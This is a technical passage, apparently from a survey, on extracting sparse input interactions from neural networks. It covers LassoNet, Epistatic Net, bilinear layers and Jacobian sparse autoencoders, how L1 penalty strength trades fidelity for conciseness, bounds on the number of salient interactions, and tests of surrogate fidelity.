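LassoNet, the input-selection method of Lemhadri and colleagues, applies an L1 penalty only to the direct connection θⱼ from each input j to the output. It also limits each of that input's first-layer weights to at most M|θⱼ| in absolute value, where the researcher chooses M, so an input with θⱼ = 0 has no effect on the output. If M is zero, only the direct connections remain and the method is an ordinary LASSO on single variables.

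LassoNet produces a list of inputs, which does not show how the network combines them. It would need to keep all three variables for both x₁x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂x₃, although a different pair interacts in each. It can still make extraction easier by reducing the number of inputs. If it keeps only ten of 100, the retrained network has 1,024 masks, few enough for the AND–OR procedure. The extracted interactions would again describe the retrained network, not the original.

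Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues (2021), in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*, instead penalise the interactions themselves during training. Their networks predict a biological property, such as a protein's fluorescence, from the mutations it carries. Interactions between mutations, which biologists call epistasis, matter for this, but laboratories can usually measure only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Training minimises

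Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + α Σ over T of |F(T)|,

where yᵢ is the measured property of sequence xᵢ, g is the network, F(T) is one of the network's parity coefficients (up to a constant factor) and α is the penalty strength.

At every training step, Epistatic Net runs the network on all 2ᵈ combinations of d mutation sites and calculates the parity coefficients from the outputs. It penalises the sum of their absolute values, as a parity LASSO does. Each coefficient depends on the network's weights, so training can use the penalty's gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the sum. Unlike the LASSO problem, this one is not convex, so training may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

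Aghazadeh and colleagues chose datasets for which laboratories had measured every combination, so they could compare the network's interactions with the measured ones. Five parity coefficients explained more than 80% of the variance in each of four bacterial datasets. They trained several models on 31% of the combinations in one of these, an *Escherichia coli* dataset. The table compares each model's coefficients with those from the complete measurements.

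| Model | R² with measured coefficients |
|---|---|
| Network with Epistatic Net | 0.67 |
| LASSO, interactions up to order two | 0.53 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.51 |
| Network without Epistatic Net | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 0.36 |
| LASSO, higher orders included | 0.18 |

The LASSO models fit the measurements directly, without a network. Including higher-order terms made the LASSO worse because it selected a third-order interaction that was not in the measurements.

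In another dataset covering 13 mutation sites in a fluorescent protein, the network without Epistatic Net needed up to three times as many training examples to reach the same accuracy. Ordinary L1 and squared penalties on its weights did not eliminate this difference. This supports Aghazadeh and colleagues' argument that penalising weights is unlikely to produce sparse interactions, because the interactions are a complicated nonlinear function of the weights.

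Running the network on every combination becomes impractical beyond about 25 sites. A scalable version replaces the L1 penalty with a decoding algorithm, much like the one in SPEX, that finds the network's largest coefficients from a sample of combinations. It alternates between this step and training the network to stay close to a function built from those coefficients. For a protein with 80 binary inputs, it ran the network on 215,040 combinations, and R² on unseen proteins rose by at least 0.035. The gain was larger, over 0.1, on the 13-site protein, which had more interactions between sites to make sparse.

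### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer replaces the ReLU with multiplication. Each hidden unit k calculates two weighted sums of the inputs, with weights wₖ and vₖ, and multiplies them. If the output gives unit k a weight of uₖ, then

y = Σₖ uₖ (wₖ·x)(vₖ·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with Qᵢⱼ = Σₖ uₖ wₖᵢ vₖⱼ.

The interaction coefficient of two different inputs i and j is therefore Qᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ. A researcher can calculate every pairwise coefficient from the weights without masking any inputs. With a baseline of zero, the AND effect of the pair at a given input is (Qᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ)xᵢxⱼ, and all effects of order three or more are zero.

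These coefficients are exact even where NID's rule would give the wrong answer. For example, x₁ and x₂ do not interact in a unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². NID's rule would still give them a nonzero interaction strength, because both inputs have weights of absolute size 1 in both sums. The formula gives Q₁₂ + Q₂₁ = −1 + 1 = 0.

This approach works only if the network already has bilinear layers. In a language model, the inputs to such a layer are also numbers that earlier layers have computed from the words, rather than the words themselves. Stacking a second bilinear layer on the first gives products of up to four inputs, and the number of coefficients grows quickly.

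A layer with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairwise coefficients, so exactness alone does not give a short list. Existing decompositions shorten it with eigenvectors. Replacing Q with the symmetric matrix B = ½(Q + Qᵀ) leaves the output unchanged, and B has an expansion

y = Σᵣ μᵣ (qᵣ·x)²,

where the eigenvectors qᵣ are perpendicular directions in the input and the eigenvalues μᵣ are their weights. The researcher keeps the few directions with the largest |μᵣ|. There is no L1 penalty in this procedure.

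A function described by a few eigenvectors can still have many interacting pairs of inputs. For example, (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)² needs only one eigenvector, but all 4,950 pairs of its inputs interact. Conversely, x₁x₂ has a single interacting pair but needs two eigenvectors, since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Eigenvectors also usually give some weight to every input, so a reader may have to interpret a direction that mixes hundreds of inputs.

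An L1 penalty could produce explanations with named pairs instead. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, their pairwise products are uncorrelated, and a LASSO on the products soft-thresholds each exact coefficient. This has little advantage over keeping the largest coefficients, which would also preserve their sizes. A penalty could help more when the inputs are correlated, because a LASSO fitted to real activations accounts for correlations between the products. One could also penalise the entries of the directions qᵣ, so that each direction involves only a few inputs. The explanation could then remain short for a function like (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − (x₄ + x₅)², which has two directions but four interacting pairs. Either way, the explanation loses the exactness that makes bilinear layers attractive.

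### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Most existing language models do not have layers whose weights give interactions directly. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) freeze the model and learn new variables in which the connections through one of its layers are sparse.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of features. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values s, most of them zero, and a decoder uses s to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. Farnik and colleagues train one autoencoder on the inputs to a model's MLP, a feedforward block inside each layer, and another on the MLP's outputs. Each autoencoder keeps only the k largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

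Consider the function that takes the input features, decodes them, runs the frozen MLP and encodes the result. Its Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of this function, so Jᵢⱼ measures how much output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly. The training loss is

mean squared error(x, x̂) + mean squared error(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where y and ŷ are the MLP's true output and its reconstruction. When λ is zero, this trains two ordinary sparse autoencoders. A larger λ favours features for which each output depends on few inputs.

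With 32,000 features on each side, J has about a billion entries for every token. But only active features can have nonzero derivatives, so with k = 32 there are at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries to compute. For an MLP with first-layer weights W₁ and second-layer weights W₂, these entries come from the product

J = E W₂ G W₁ D,

where D contains the decoder weights of the active input features, E contains the encoder weights of the active output features, and G is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes. On a small model, training a pair of autoencoders this way took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder. The penalty therefore adds little to the time that two autoencoders would take anyway.

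The L1 penalty makes many derivatives small but not exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count the derivatives above small thresholds such as 0.01. They report far fewer of these than with ordinary autoencoders. In the language model Pythia-410m, the mean absolute derivative was below 0.0007 for half of the feature pairs that were ever active together. It reached about 0.4 for one of the strongest pairs, whose features both respond to words like "didn" just before "'t".

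How much the penalty worsens reconstruction depends on λ. For Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues found the best trade-off at about λ = 0.5. At that value, replacing the activations with their reconstructions made the model's predictions only slightly worse than with ordinary autoencoders. For the smaller Pythia-70m, the best value was about 1. When λ was above 1, all the measures of reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. The features' interpretability scores were similar with and without the penalty.

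An L1 penalty also shrinks the entries it keeps, which can distort a count of small derivatives. Farnik acknowledges this in the announcement of the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. A commenter there points out that if an MLP's outputs all shrank by the same factor, more derivatives would fall below 0.01, but the computation would be no sparser. The paper checks for this by comparing measures that depend on all the entries with measures that depend mainly on the largest ones. The measures that depend on all the entries fell much more, so most of the change was real sparsity. Farnik also reports slightly better results with SCAD, a penalty that resembles L1 near zero but stops growing for large values and so shrinks them less.

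A derivative describes only the effect of a small change, and an output feature may switch on or off after a larger one. To check this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input features whose median value was 2.5. The derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output for 97.7% of the pairs of input and output features. In most of the other cases, the derivative was near zero but the output changed a lot. At that rate, about 24 of the 1,024 possible connections for a token would be wrong, which could matter if the explanation includes only a few dozen connections.

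Each entry of J links one input feature to one output feature, so it is not an interaction between inputs. Sparse derivatives do limit where interactions can occur. For example, if an output feature responds to only five input features, any interactions in it must be among those five. Farnik and colleagues found that 88% of the one-to-one relationships were linear when the other features stayed fixed, but inputs can still interact when each relationship is linear, as in the product s₁s₂, which is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. Finding interactions would require a further step, such as checking how the derivative for one feature changes when another is removed.

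In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can do without the weaker connections. They ranked the connections between two autoencoders in a toy language model with 216,000 parameters by importance, then removed progressively more of them and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They plotted this change against the number of connections and used the area under the curve as a score, so a lower score means that fewer connections are enough.

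The Jacobian autoencoders' total score over four layers was 8.5% lower than that of ordinary ones, and lower is better. They did 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14.1% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, which Fillingham and colleagues suspect was due to a poorly chosen λ, but both scores there were too small to affect the total much. The overall gain is modest compared with the large drop in the number of big derivatives, and it comes from one very small model.

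Fillingham and colleagues also propose Staircase autoencoders, which let each layer reuse earlier layers' features and don't penalize connections. They report a 60% improvement over ordinary autoencoders across feedforward blocks, but this score divides the area by the number of possible connections, and the Staircase design increases that number. Without that division, Staircase autoencoders scored worse than ordinary ones in three of the four blocks. Staircase autoencoders also work across a whole transformer block, including its attention, where Fillingham and colleagues could not train Jacobian autoencoders effectively.

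## How the strength of the penalty trades fidelity for conciseness

A stronger L1 penalty gives a shorter list of interactions and a less accurate surrogate. The surrogate loses accuracy because the penalty removes some terms and shrinks the rest. In an invented example, suppose a network's output over all 32 masks of five words is a sum of five parity terms, one for each word, with coefficients 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1.

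When the objective uses half the average squared error, the LASSO soft-thresholds each coefficient by λ. Because the terms are orthonormal, the average squared error is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients, and the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, 10.70. Fidelity, measured by R², is therefore 1 − (average squared error)/10.70.

| λ | Coefficients in the surrogate | R² | R² after refitting | Lost by dropping terms | Lost by shrinkage |
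|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8, 1.0, 0.2, −0.1, 0 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.929 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.631 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.210 |

At λ = 0.5, the two surviving terms are each off by 0.5 and together add 0.50 to the squared error. The three dropped terms add 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. Refitting the surviving terms without a penalty restores them to 3.0 and 1.2, which reduces the squared error to 0.26.

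In all three rows, shrinking the surviving terms adds more squared error than dropping the others. Each surviving term adds λ², while each dropped term adds the square of its coefficient, which is at most λ². Dropping can still add more error in total if the network has many small effects.

Raising λ doesn't always shorten the list of terms. The surrogate has the same two terms from λ = 0.4 until just below 1.2. Refitting gives an R² of 0.976 throughout this range, but without refitting, R² falls from 0.946 to about 0.707. A plot of R² against λ without refitting would therefore show a steep loss of fidelity with no gain in conciseness.

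### Four controls

Researchers also use three other controls, sometimes together with an L1 objective.

| Control | What the researcher fixes | What the method optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength λ | the cost of absolute effect size relative to squared error | the sum of squared error and penalty |
| Tolerance ε | the largest error allowed at any mask | the sum of absolute effects within that limit |
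| Cut-off | the smallest effect on the list | nothing, since it filters a finished list |
| Number of terms | the length of the list | nothing beyond a ranking by size |

Published tolerances are usually a percentage of the gap between the outputs on the full and blank inputs. Li and Zhang (2023) suggested 5%. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 2% of the average gap across inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 2% of each input's own gap in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, which studies how removing some of a network's weights changes its interactions.

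In the five-word example, the gap is 8.8. A 5% tolerance is 0.44, which is enough to drop the terms of size 0.3 and 0.1, since their combined error is never more than 0.4. The shortest list then has three terms. A 2% tolerance is 0.176, which is enough to drop only the smallest term, so the shortest list has four.

Minimising the sum of absolute effects does not necessarily find those lists. With a tolerance of 0.44, one solution drops the two smallest terms and shrinks another by 0.04. A second solution keeps all five terms and shrinks the largest coefficient from 3.0 to 2.56. In both, the absolute coefficients sum to 4.56, and no surrogate within the tolerance has a smaller sum. This is because the network outputs 5.0 at the mask where all five contributions are positive, so the surrogate must output at least 4.56 there, and its absolute coefficients must sum to at least its output. The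 squared-error version has a unique solution in this example because the terms are orthonormal.

A tolerance guarantees a minimum R². If the error is at most ε at every mask, R² is at least 1 − ε²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the output. For the 5% tolerance here, that minimum is 0.982. A high R² does not guarantee a small error at every mask. The refitted two-term surrogate has an R² of 0.976, but it is off by 0.8 at a quarter of the masks, where the contributions of the three missing terms have the same sign. This error is 9% of the gap, well outside either tolerance.

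Cut-offs can be absolute or relative. Zhang and colleagues use the same number, 2% of the average gap, as both the tolerance and the cut-off for a salient interaction. A cut-off of 5% of the largest effect would be 0.15 in the example and would leave four terms. If the largest coefficient were 9.0 instead of 3.0, the cut-off would rise to 0.45 and leave only two terms, even with the other four coefficients unchanged. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues plot interaction strengths divided by the largest effect among all the inputs for a given model and dataset, so one unusually strong effect makes the interactions of every other input look weaker.

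Fixing the number of terms is the most direct way to control conciseness. For parity terms over all masks, keeping the k terms with the largest coefficients gives the highest possible R² for k terms. The refitted values in the table are examples of this, because the penalty removes the smallest terms first.

AND effects of equal size can change R² by very different amounts. An effect on one word is active in half of all masks, while an effect on five words is active in only one mask in 32. If both have size 1, leaving out the single-word effect adds 0.5 to the average squared error, and leaving out the five-word effect adds about 0.03. A cut-off or ranking by absolute size treats the two alike, so it can fill part of the extracted set with high-order effects that rarely influence the output. Such an effect may still matter a good deal for the full input, where it is always active.

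### Choosing λ by cross-validation

Five-fold cross-validation divides the sampled masks into five groups. For each candidate λ, the researcher fits the surrogate to four groups and measures its error on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. The researcher then chooses the λ with the lowest average error. Kang and colleagues chose λ this way for the regression methods they compared with SPEX, and Butler and colleagues did so for a LASSO on single variables.

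Cross-validation selects the λ that gives the most accurate predictions on new masks, regardless of how many interactions remain in the list. In the five-word example, where the outputs have no noise, lowering λ always improves the prediction, so cross-validation would choose the smallest value tested and keep terms that contribute almost nothing.

Some penalty is worthwhile when the estimates are noisy, but the λ that gives the best predictions can still leave many false terms in the extracted set. Suppose that the network has only the two largest terms, with coefficients 3.0 and 1.2, and that the candidate list contains another 1,000 terms whose true coefficients are zero. Suppose also that the limited sample of masks gives each estimated coefficient an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected results are roughly as follows.

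| λ | True terms kept | False terms kept | R² on new masks | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2 | 15 | 0.984 | 0.89 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.998 |

The lower penalty is close to the best possible for prediction. It shrinks the two true terms less, which improves prediction more than the 15 false terms harm it, since the penalty has shrunk those to nearly zero. Cross-validation on the ordinary LASSO would tend to select this penalty and return 17 terms, 15 of which only fit noise in the sample.

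Refitting the surviving terms without the penalty reverses the order. The false terms return to their full estimated sizes and make predictions worse, while the two true terms are no longer shrunk. A researcher who wants the right set should therefore refit the surviving terms for each λ before measuring the error on the held-out masks. This works well in the example because the true effects are much larger than the noise. When effects are close to the size of the noise, no choice of λ can reliably separate true terms from false ones.

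Cross-validation also cannot make up for terms missing from the candidate list. A LASSO with only single-variable terms cannot represent an interaction at any value of λ. Butler and colleagues found that the fidelity of their single-variable LASSO levelled off as they added masks, while ProxySPEX continued to improve.

### How many interactions remain

Zhang and colleagues found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input in tests on 1,000 images, 100 sentences and 100 motorbikes. Each average is below 8% of the number of possible AND and OR effects.

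The counts also reportedly stayed fairly stable across language models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. This is some evidence that a larger network doesn't need a longer list of interactions, at least for ten variables.

In their pruning study, Li and colleagues pooled the effects from 100 inputs for each network. They found that typically no more than 5,000 were strong enough to matter, an average of about 50 per input, though some inputs may need many more. They describe the remaining effects as negligible without stating a cut-off, which makes the count hard to compare with other studies. Elsewhere in the paper they give a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input, as do Zhang, Cheng and colleagues.

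These counts come after L1 minimization has moved effects between the AND and OR lists and reduced them through adjustments within the tolerance. They show that a short list exists under those settings, but not how long it would be with a tolerance of zero or a cut-off half as large.

Butler and colleagues measured fidelity against the number of terms more directly. The roughly 200 largest parity coefficients from ProxySPEX's trees matched the fidelity of the full set. By comparison, a hundred trees of depth 5 can have up to about 100,000 coefficients. Movie reviews needed more coefficients than image–caption pairs, which have fewer variables.

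The curve of R² against the number of parity coefficients can never get steeper, because coefficients are added from largest to smallest and each adds its square to the explained variance. If all the coefficients were the same size, R² would rise in a straight line until the last one, so a plateau near 200 means that their sizes fall off quickly. ProxySPEX selects these terms by rank, without an L1 penalty, so the plateau is evidence of sparsity that doesn't depend on the choice of λ. It does depend on the trees, which might miss some of the network's effects.

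The figure of 200 can't be compared directly with the roughly 50 interactions in the AND–OR studies, because the inputs have many more variables and a single AND effect on five words takes 32 parity terms to express.

### A bound on the number of salient interactions

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect few salient interactions. Their upper bound for one input is

U = M/(ηε),

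where ε is both the tolerance and the cut-off, M depends on how the network's average output changes as more variables appear, and η measures how much the interactions cancel.

If K interactions have absolute effects larger than ε, those absolute effects sum to more than Kε. K is therefore less than the sum of all the absolute effects divided by ε. This is true of any list of numbers, including effects computed from random outputs, so a useful bound requires showing that the sum is small.

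To do this, Zhang and colleagues group the interactions by order. Let A_and(k) be the sum of all AND effects of order k, with their signs, and let A_or(k) be the same for OR effects. The cancellation coefficient is

η = Σ over k of (|A_and(k)| + |A_or(k)|) / Σ over S of (|I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|).

The ratio η is the sum of the absolute group totals divided by the sum of the absolute effects, where each group contains the effects of the same kind and order. It equals 1 if all effects within each group have the same sign, and it approaches 0 if positive and negative effects within each group cancel.

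The group totals are easier to study than the individual effects. Let v̄(k) be the network's average output over all masks that keep exactly k of the n variables. An AND interaction of order j is active in a fraction "k choose j" / "n choose j" of those masks, and an OR interaction of order j is active in all but a fraction "n − k choose j" / "n choose j". The surrogate's average over the same masks therefore depends only on the group totals. With ten variables, this leaves 22 unknown totals instead of 2,048 unknown effects.

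M is the smallest possible sum of absolute group totals for which the totals reproduce every v̄(k) to within ε. If the absolute group totals of the extracted interactions sum to M, the interactions' absolute effects sum to M/η, and at most M/(ηε) interactions can have an absolute effect above ε. If the absolute group totals sum to more than M, this bound grows in proportion.

The output is scaled to be 0 on the blank input and less than 1 on the full input. Under this scaling, two conditions on the averages help keep M small.

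- Monotonicity: v̄(k) increases with every additional variable.
- Smoothness: the change in slope, |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)|, is never more than C/n, where C is a constant.

The average output can rise and fall only if positive and negative group totals partly cancel, which increases M. The invented "never fails" example violates monotonicity because the average output is 0.5 with neither word, −1.5 with one word and 3 with both. In a longer input, averaging over many masks may hide a dip like this. An input that the network misclassifies could also violate monotonicity, since showing more of it may lower the score of the true class.

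Smoothness matters because a function can require large effects even when its average output never falls as more variables are present. One example is a function of ten variables that is 1 when at least five are present and 0 otherwise. Its average output jumps from 0 to 1 between four and five variables. Writing it with AND interactions alone takes 638 effects whose absolute values sum to 5,503. Nearly all of this total cancels between one order and the next.

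As a simple case, suppose the average output of a ten-variable input rises evenly from 0 to 1. First-order effects totaling 1 − ε can match it to within ε, and no smaller total can come that close to the output on the full input, so M = 1 − ε. The table gives the resulting bound for η = 0.1 and for the average values of η that Zhang and colleagues measured in language models and image classifiers.

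| Tolerance ε | η = 0.376 (language models) | η = 0.247 (image classifiers) | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 77 | 190 |
| 0.02 | 130 | 198 | 490 |
| 0.01 | 263 | 401 | 990 |

A tighter tolerance permits more terms for two reasons. The surrogate has less room to simplify the output, so M rises slightly. The cut-off also falls with ε, so smaller effects count as salient. The second reason accounts for nearly all of the increase here, as halving ε roughly doubles the bound while M goes only from 0.98 to 0.99. (The table holds η fixed, but a different tolerance would also change the extracted effects and hence η.)

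For less regular averages, Zhang and colleagues estimated M by simulation. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that met both conditions, calculated M for each and took the 95th percentile. This is a typical upper value for M, which one sampled sequence in twenty exceeds. Real networks may also produce some sequences more or less often than random sampling does.

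An earlier proof, which both Li and colleagues and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues restate, covered only AND interactions and had three conditions. The average output had to rise monotonically, no interaction could exceed a certain order, and masking could reduce the output only by a limited amount. With an exponent of 2, for example, keeping half as many variables had to preserve at least a quarter of the average rise above the blank output. The newer argument replaces the last two conditions with the smoothness condition, so it no longer rules out high-order interactions from the start.

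Zhang and colleagues report that monotonicity and smoothness hold for the majority of inputs across their models, so there could still be many exceptions. For image classifiers, they checked these conditions with 13 merged blocks but counted interactions with ten smaller ones, so the check and the counts used slightly different masks.

The theory does not predict η, but measured values were above 0.1 for over 96.6% of the inputs to language models and over 86.9% of those to image classifiers. The bound may be useless for some of the remaining inputs. In the example with evenly rising averages and ε = 0.02, the bound exceeds the total number of possible effects, 2,048, once η falls below about 0.024.

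High-order interactions seem especially likely to cancel out. When Li and colleagues removed a small share of the weights from two image classifiers, the interactions that disappeared were mostly of order four or higher, and their effects added up to only about 4% of the sum of their absolute sizes. Some of this cancellation may have been between different orders, which η does not measure.

Calculating η for an input requires the absolute sizes of all its extracted interactions, and a researcher who has those can count how many exceed ε. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why the counts are low than for predicting them for a new input. It also does not identify which interactions are salient.

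The bound also does not guarantee that the salient interactions alone can reproduce the output. The tolerance applies to the complete list, and dropping many effects just below ε can cause a large error. In the example with η = 0.376 and ε = 0.02, the absolute effects sum to 2.6, so the discarded ones could contribute far more than 0.02 at some masks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested shortened lists separately and found an average R² of 0.997 with the 100 largest effects.

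## Testing the extracted interactions against the original network

A complete list of effects matches a network's outputs exactly, but it would match random numbers just as well. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues present two validations of their interactions' fidelity: the theorem that guarantees this match and an experiment. Only the experiment can count as evidence, because the theorem holds for every network. Chen and colleagues, who prove the AND–OR version, concede that exact matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. A useful test must be one that some networks would fail, and the simplest way to create one is to limit the number of terms.

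### One hundred terms for 1,024 outputs

Zhang and colleagues tested shortened lists of interactions on the models and inputs they had used to count salient interactions. For each input, they fitted AND and OR effects to every mask (1,024 for ten variables and 512 for the motorbikes' nine parts), kept the 100 largest effects and added a constant that made the average error zero. The shortened surrogates had an R² of 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, so their typical error was about 5% of the output's standard deviation.

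Random outputs provide a control that needs no experiment. If the 1,024 outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, so are the 1,023 coefficients other than the constant, because the parity transform only rotates and rescales the table. The fraction of variance that a set of terms explains is its share of the sum of squared coefficients. The 100 largest coefficients, those more than about 1.66 standard deviations from zero, together explain about 43% of the variance. An R² of 0.997 would take about 840 terms.

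This comparison is approximate because AND and OR terms form a larger dictionary, with 2,036 distinct terms besides the constant. The larger dictionary makes random outputs easier to fit, but only to a limited extent. There are about 10¹⁷² ways to choose 100 of these terms. If the terms were chosen before seeing the random outputs, they would explain about 10% of the variance on average. By a standard bound on random projections, the chance that even the best choice explains more than 70% is below one in a million. The networks' outputs therefore have a great deal of structure that random outputs lack.

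Zhang and colleagues measured the 0.997 on the same masks they used for fitting. Those were all the possible masks for ten variables, so none were left for testing, and the bound above rules out chance as the explanation for the score. But the result doesn't show how well the method would predict masks it had not seen, which matters when an input is too long to try every mask.

The average can also hide large errors. With 1,024 masks, an R² of 0.997 for one input leaves a total squared error of about three times the output's variance. If all this error fell on the full input, which is usually the one a reader wants to understand, the surrogate would be wrong there by about 1.75 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues also sum the squared errors over all inputs before computing R². Inputs whose outputs vary a lot dominate that sum, so a poor fit to an input with little variation would barely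 affect the score.

Random numbers are also an easy control to beat. A network that added up ten word scores would need only ten terms, whether or not the scores made sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a harder control, running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

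If an untrained network gives equally short lists of interactions, their shortness comes from the architecture or the masking and is not evidence of anything the network learned. Testing partly trained networks, or networks with one block reset to random weights, would help locate the source more precisely.

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) varied the input instead of the weights. They found far fewer salient AND effects for white noise than for ordinary images. This suggests that salient effects depend on recognisable content. It also means that a short list of salient effects alone does not show that the network recognises the input.

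### Masks that the fit did not use

When a method uses only a sample of the possible masks, a researcher can test its predictions on new ones. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX, which fits a sparse sum of parity terms, on 10,000 random masks per input. They used 160 film reviews with a fine-tuned DistilBERT classifier, and 100 examples each from the question-answering datasets DROP and HotpotQA with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The variables were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA.

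They compared SPEX with three methods that give each variable a single score (LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values) and three that list every interaction up to a fixed order (Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shapley and Shapley-Taylor). The table gives the average R² for some of the length groups. A dash means that listing every interaction was infeasible.

| Dataset and variables per input | SPEX | Best single-score method | Best method listing every interaction | Average terms in SPEX |
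|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
| Reviews, 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | 118 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

SPEX beat the single-score methods in every row, so interactions help predict how these models respond to masking. But Faith-Banzhaf, which lists every interaction up to third order, did slightly better than SPEX on the shorter reviews and clearly better on the shorter HotpotQA inputs.

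The table leaves out the shortest reviews, of 8 to 15 words, where SPEX scored 1.00. SPEX nominally uses more masks than exist for most of these reviews, so most of the test masks had already been used to fit it.

SHAP's R² was often below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average output, and fell to −17.31 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Shapley values are designed to divide up the output on the full input, not to predict outputs on randomly masked inputs. A low R² therefore shows that a set of scores makes a poor surrogate for the network, but the scores may still serve their intended purpose.

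A low score for SPEX can also have two explanations. On the longest reviews, where 29% of the variance remained unexplained, DistilBERT may respond to many small combinations that no short list can cover, or SPEX may have missed a short list that exists. Running SPEX again with more masks would help distinguish these explanations, since a better search should raise R² only if there is a better list to find. The scores are not directly comparable with 0.997, because Zhang and colleagues masked about ten chosen variables and usually left the rest of the input intact, while Kang and colleagues applied masking to the whole input.

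ProxySPEX fits trees to the masked outputs and reads parity terms from the trees. Butler and colleagues tested it on 1,000 masks per input, using longer examples from the same three datasets and adding image–caption pairs. They gave each method the same number of masks, within the range set by their n·log₂(n) rule. ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a LASSO on single variables. With these smaller samples, SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the upper end of the range.

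In both studies, the test masks also remove about half of the input, so a high score on long texts provides almost no information about inputs with only a few words missing.

### Removing the inputs that matter most

A removal test checks the surrogate on inputs close to the full input. The researcher uses the surrogate to choose the r variables whose removal should change the output most, masks them, and measures how much the network's output changes. Kang and colleagues divide this change by the size of the output on the full input.

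The invented "never fails" example shows why interactions can affect which words the test removes. Suppose the other four words have almost no effect and the test removes two words. A method with one score per word gives "never" and "fails" the highest scores, so the test removes both and the output falls from 3 to 0.5, a change of 2.5. With a surrogate that includes the pair interaction, the test removes "never" and one of the other four words. This leaves "fails" in place, and the output falls to −2, a change of 5.

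Finding the best set of words to remove takes some work when the surrogate has interactions, because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 words from 100. Butler and colleagues convert the parity terms into AND terms and give each AND term a variable that equals 1 only if all of its words remain. The surrogate's output is then a linear function of these variables, so an integer-programming solver can find the best set. Solving took negligible time compared with running the language model.

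For inputs with 32 to 63 variables, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on film reviews and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it did better than the single-score methods. ProxySPEX found more influential inputs than the LASSO on all four of its datasets, while SPEX, given the same number of masks, did so only on film reviews.

A surrogate that passes this test can identify inputs whose joint removal changes the output a lot. Passing doesn't confirm the individual interactions, because a surrogate that puts the right words in the wrong groups may select the same inputs for removal. If the surrogate fails, it has missed something influential or predicts poorly for nearly intact inputs. The score divides the change in output by the full input's logit, so even a small change produces a large score when that logit is near zero.

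Other studies measure comprehensiveness by removing features in order of importance and averaging the change in the model's confidence as more are removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers affects explanations, uses both this measure and the reverse test, sufficiency, which keeps only the most important features and masks the rest. Sufficiency scores should be low, unlike comprehensiveness scores, because the retained features should be enough to preserve the prediction.

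In these tests, interactions may look better than single words just because removing them masks more text. Removing the top five pairs can mask ten words, while removing the top five single words masks only five. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the number of explanations for each input so that every type of explanation masks the same number of tokens. Kang et al. and Butler et al. avoid the problem by fixing the number of removed variables.

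### Comparing with known answers

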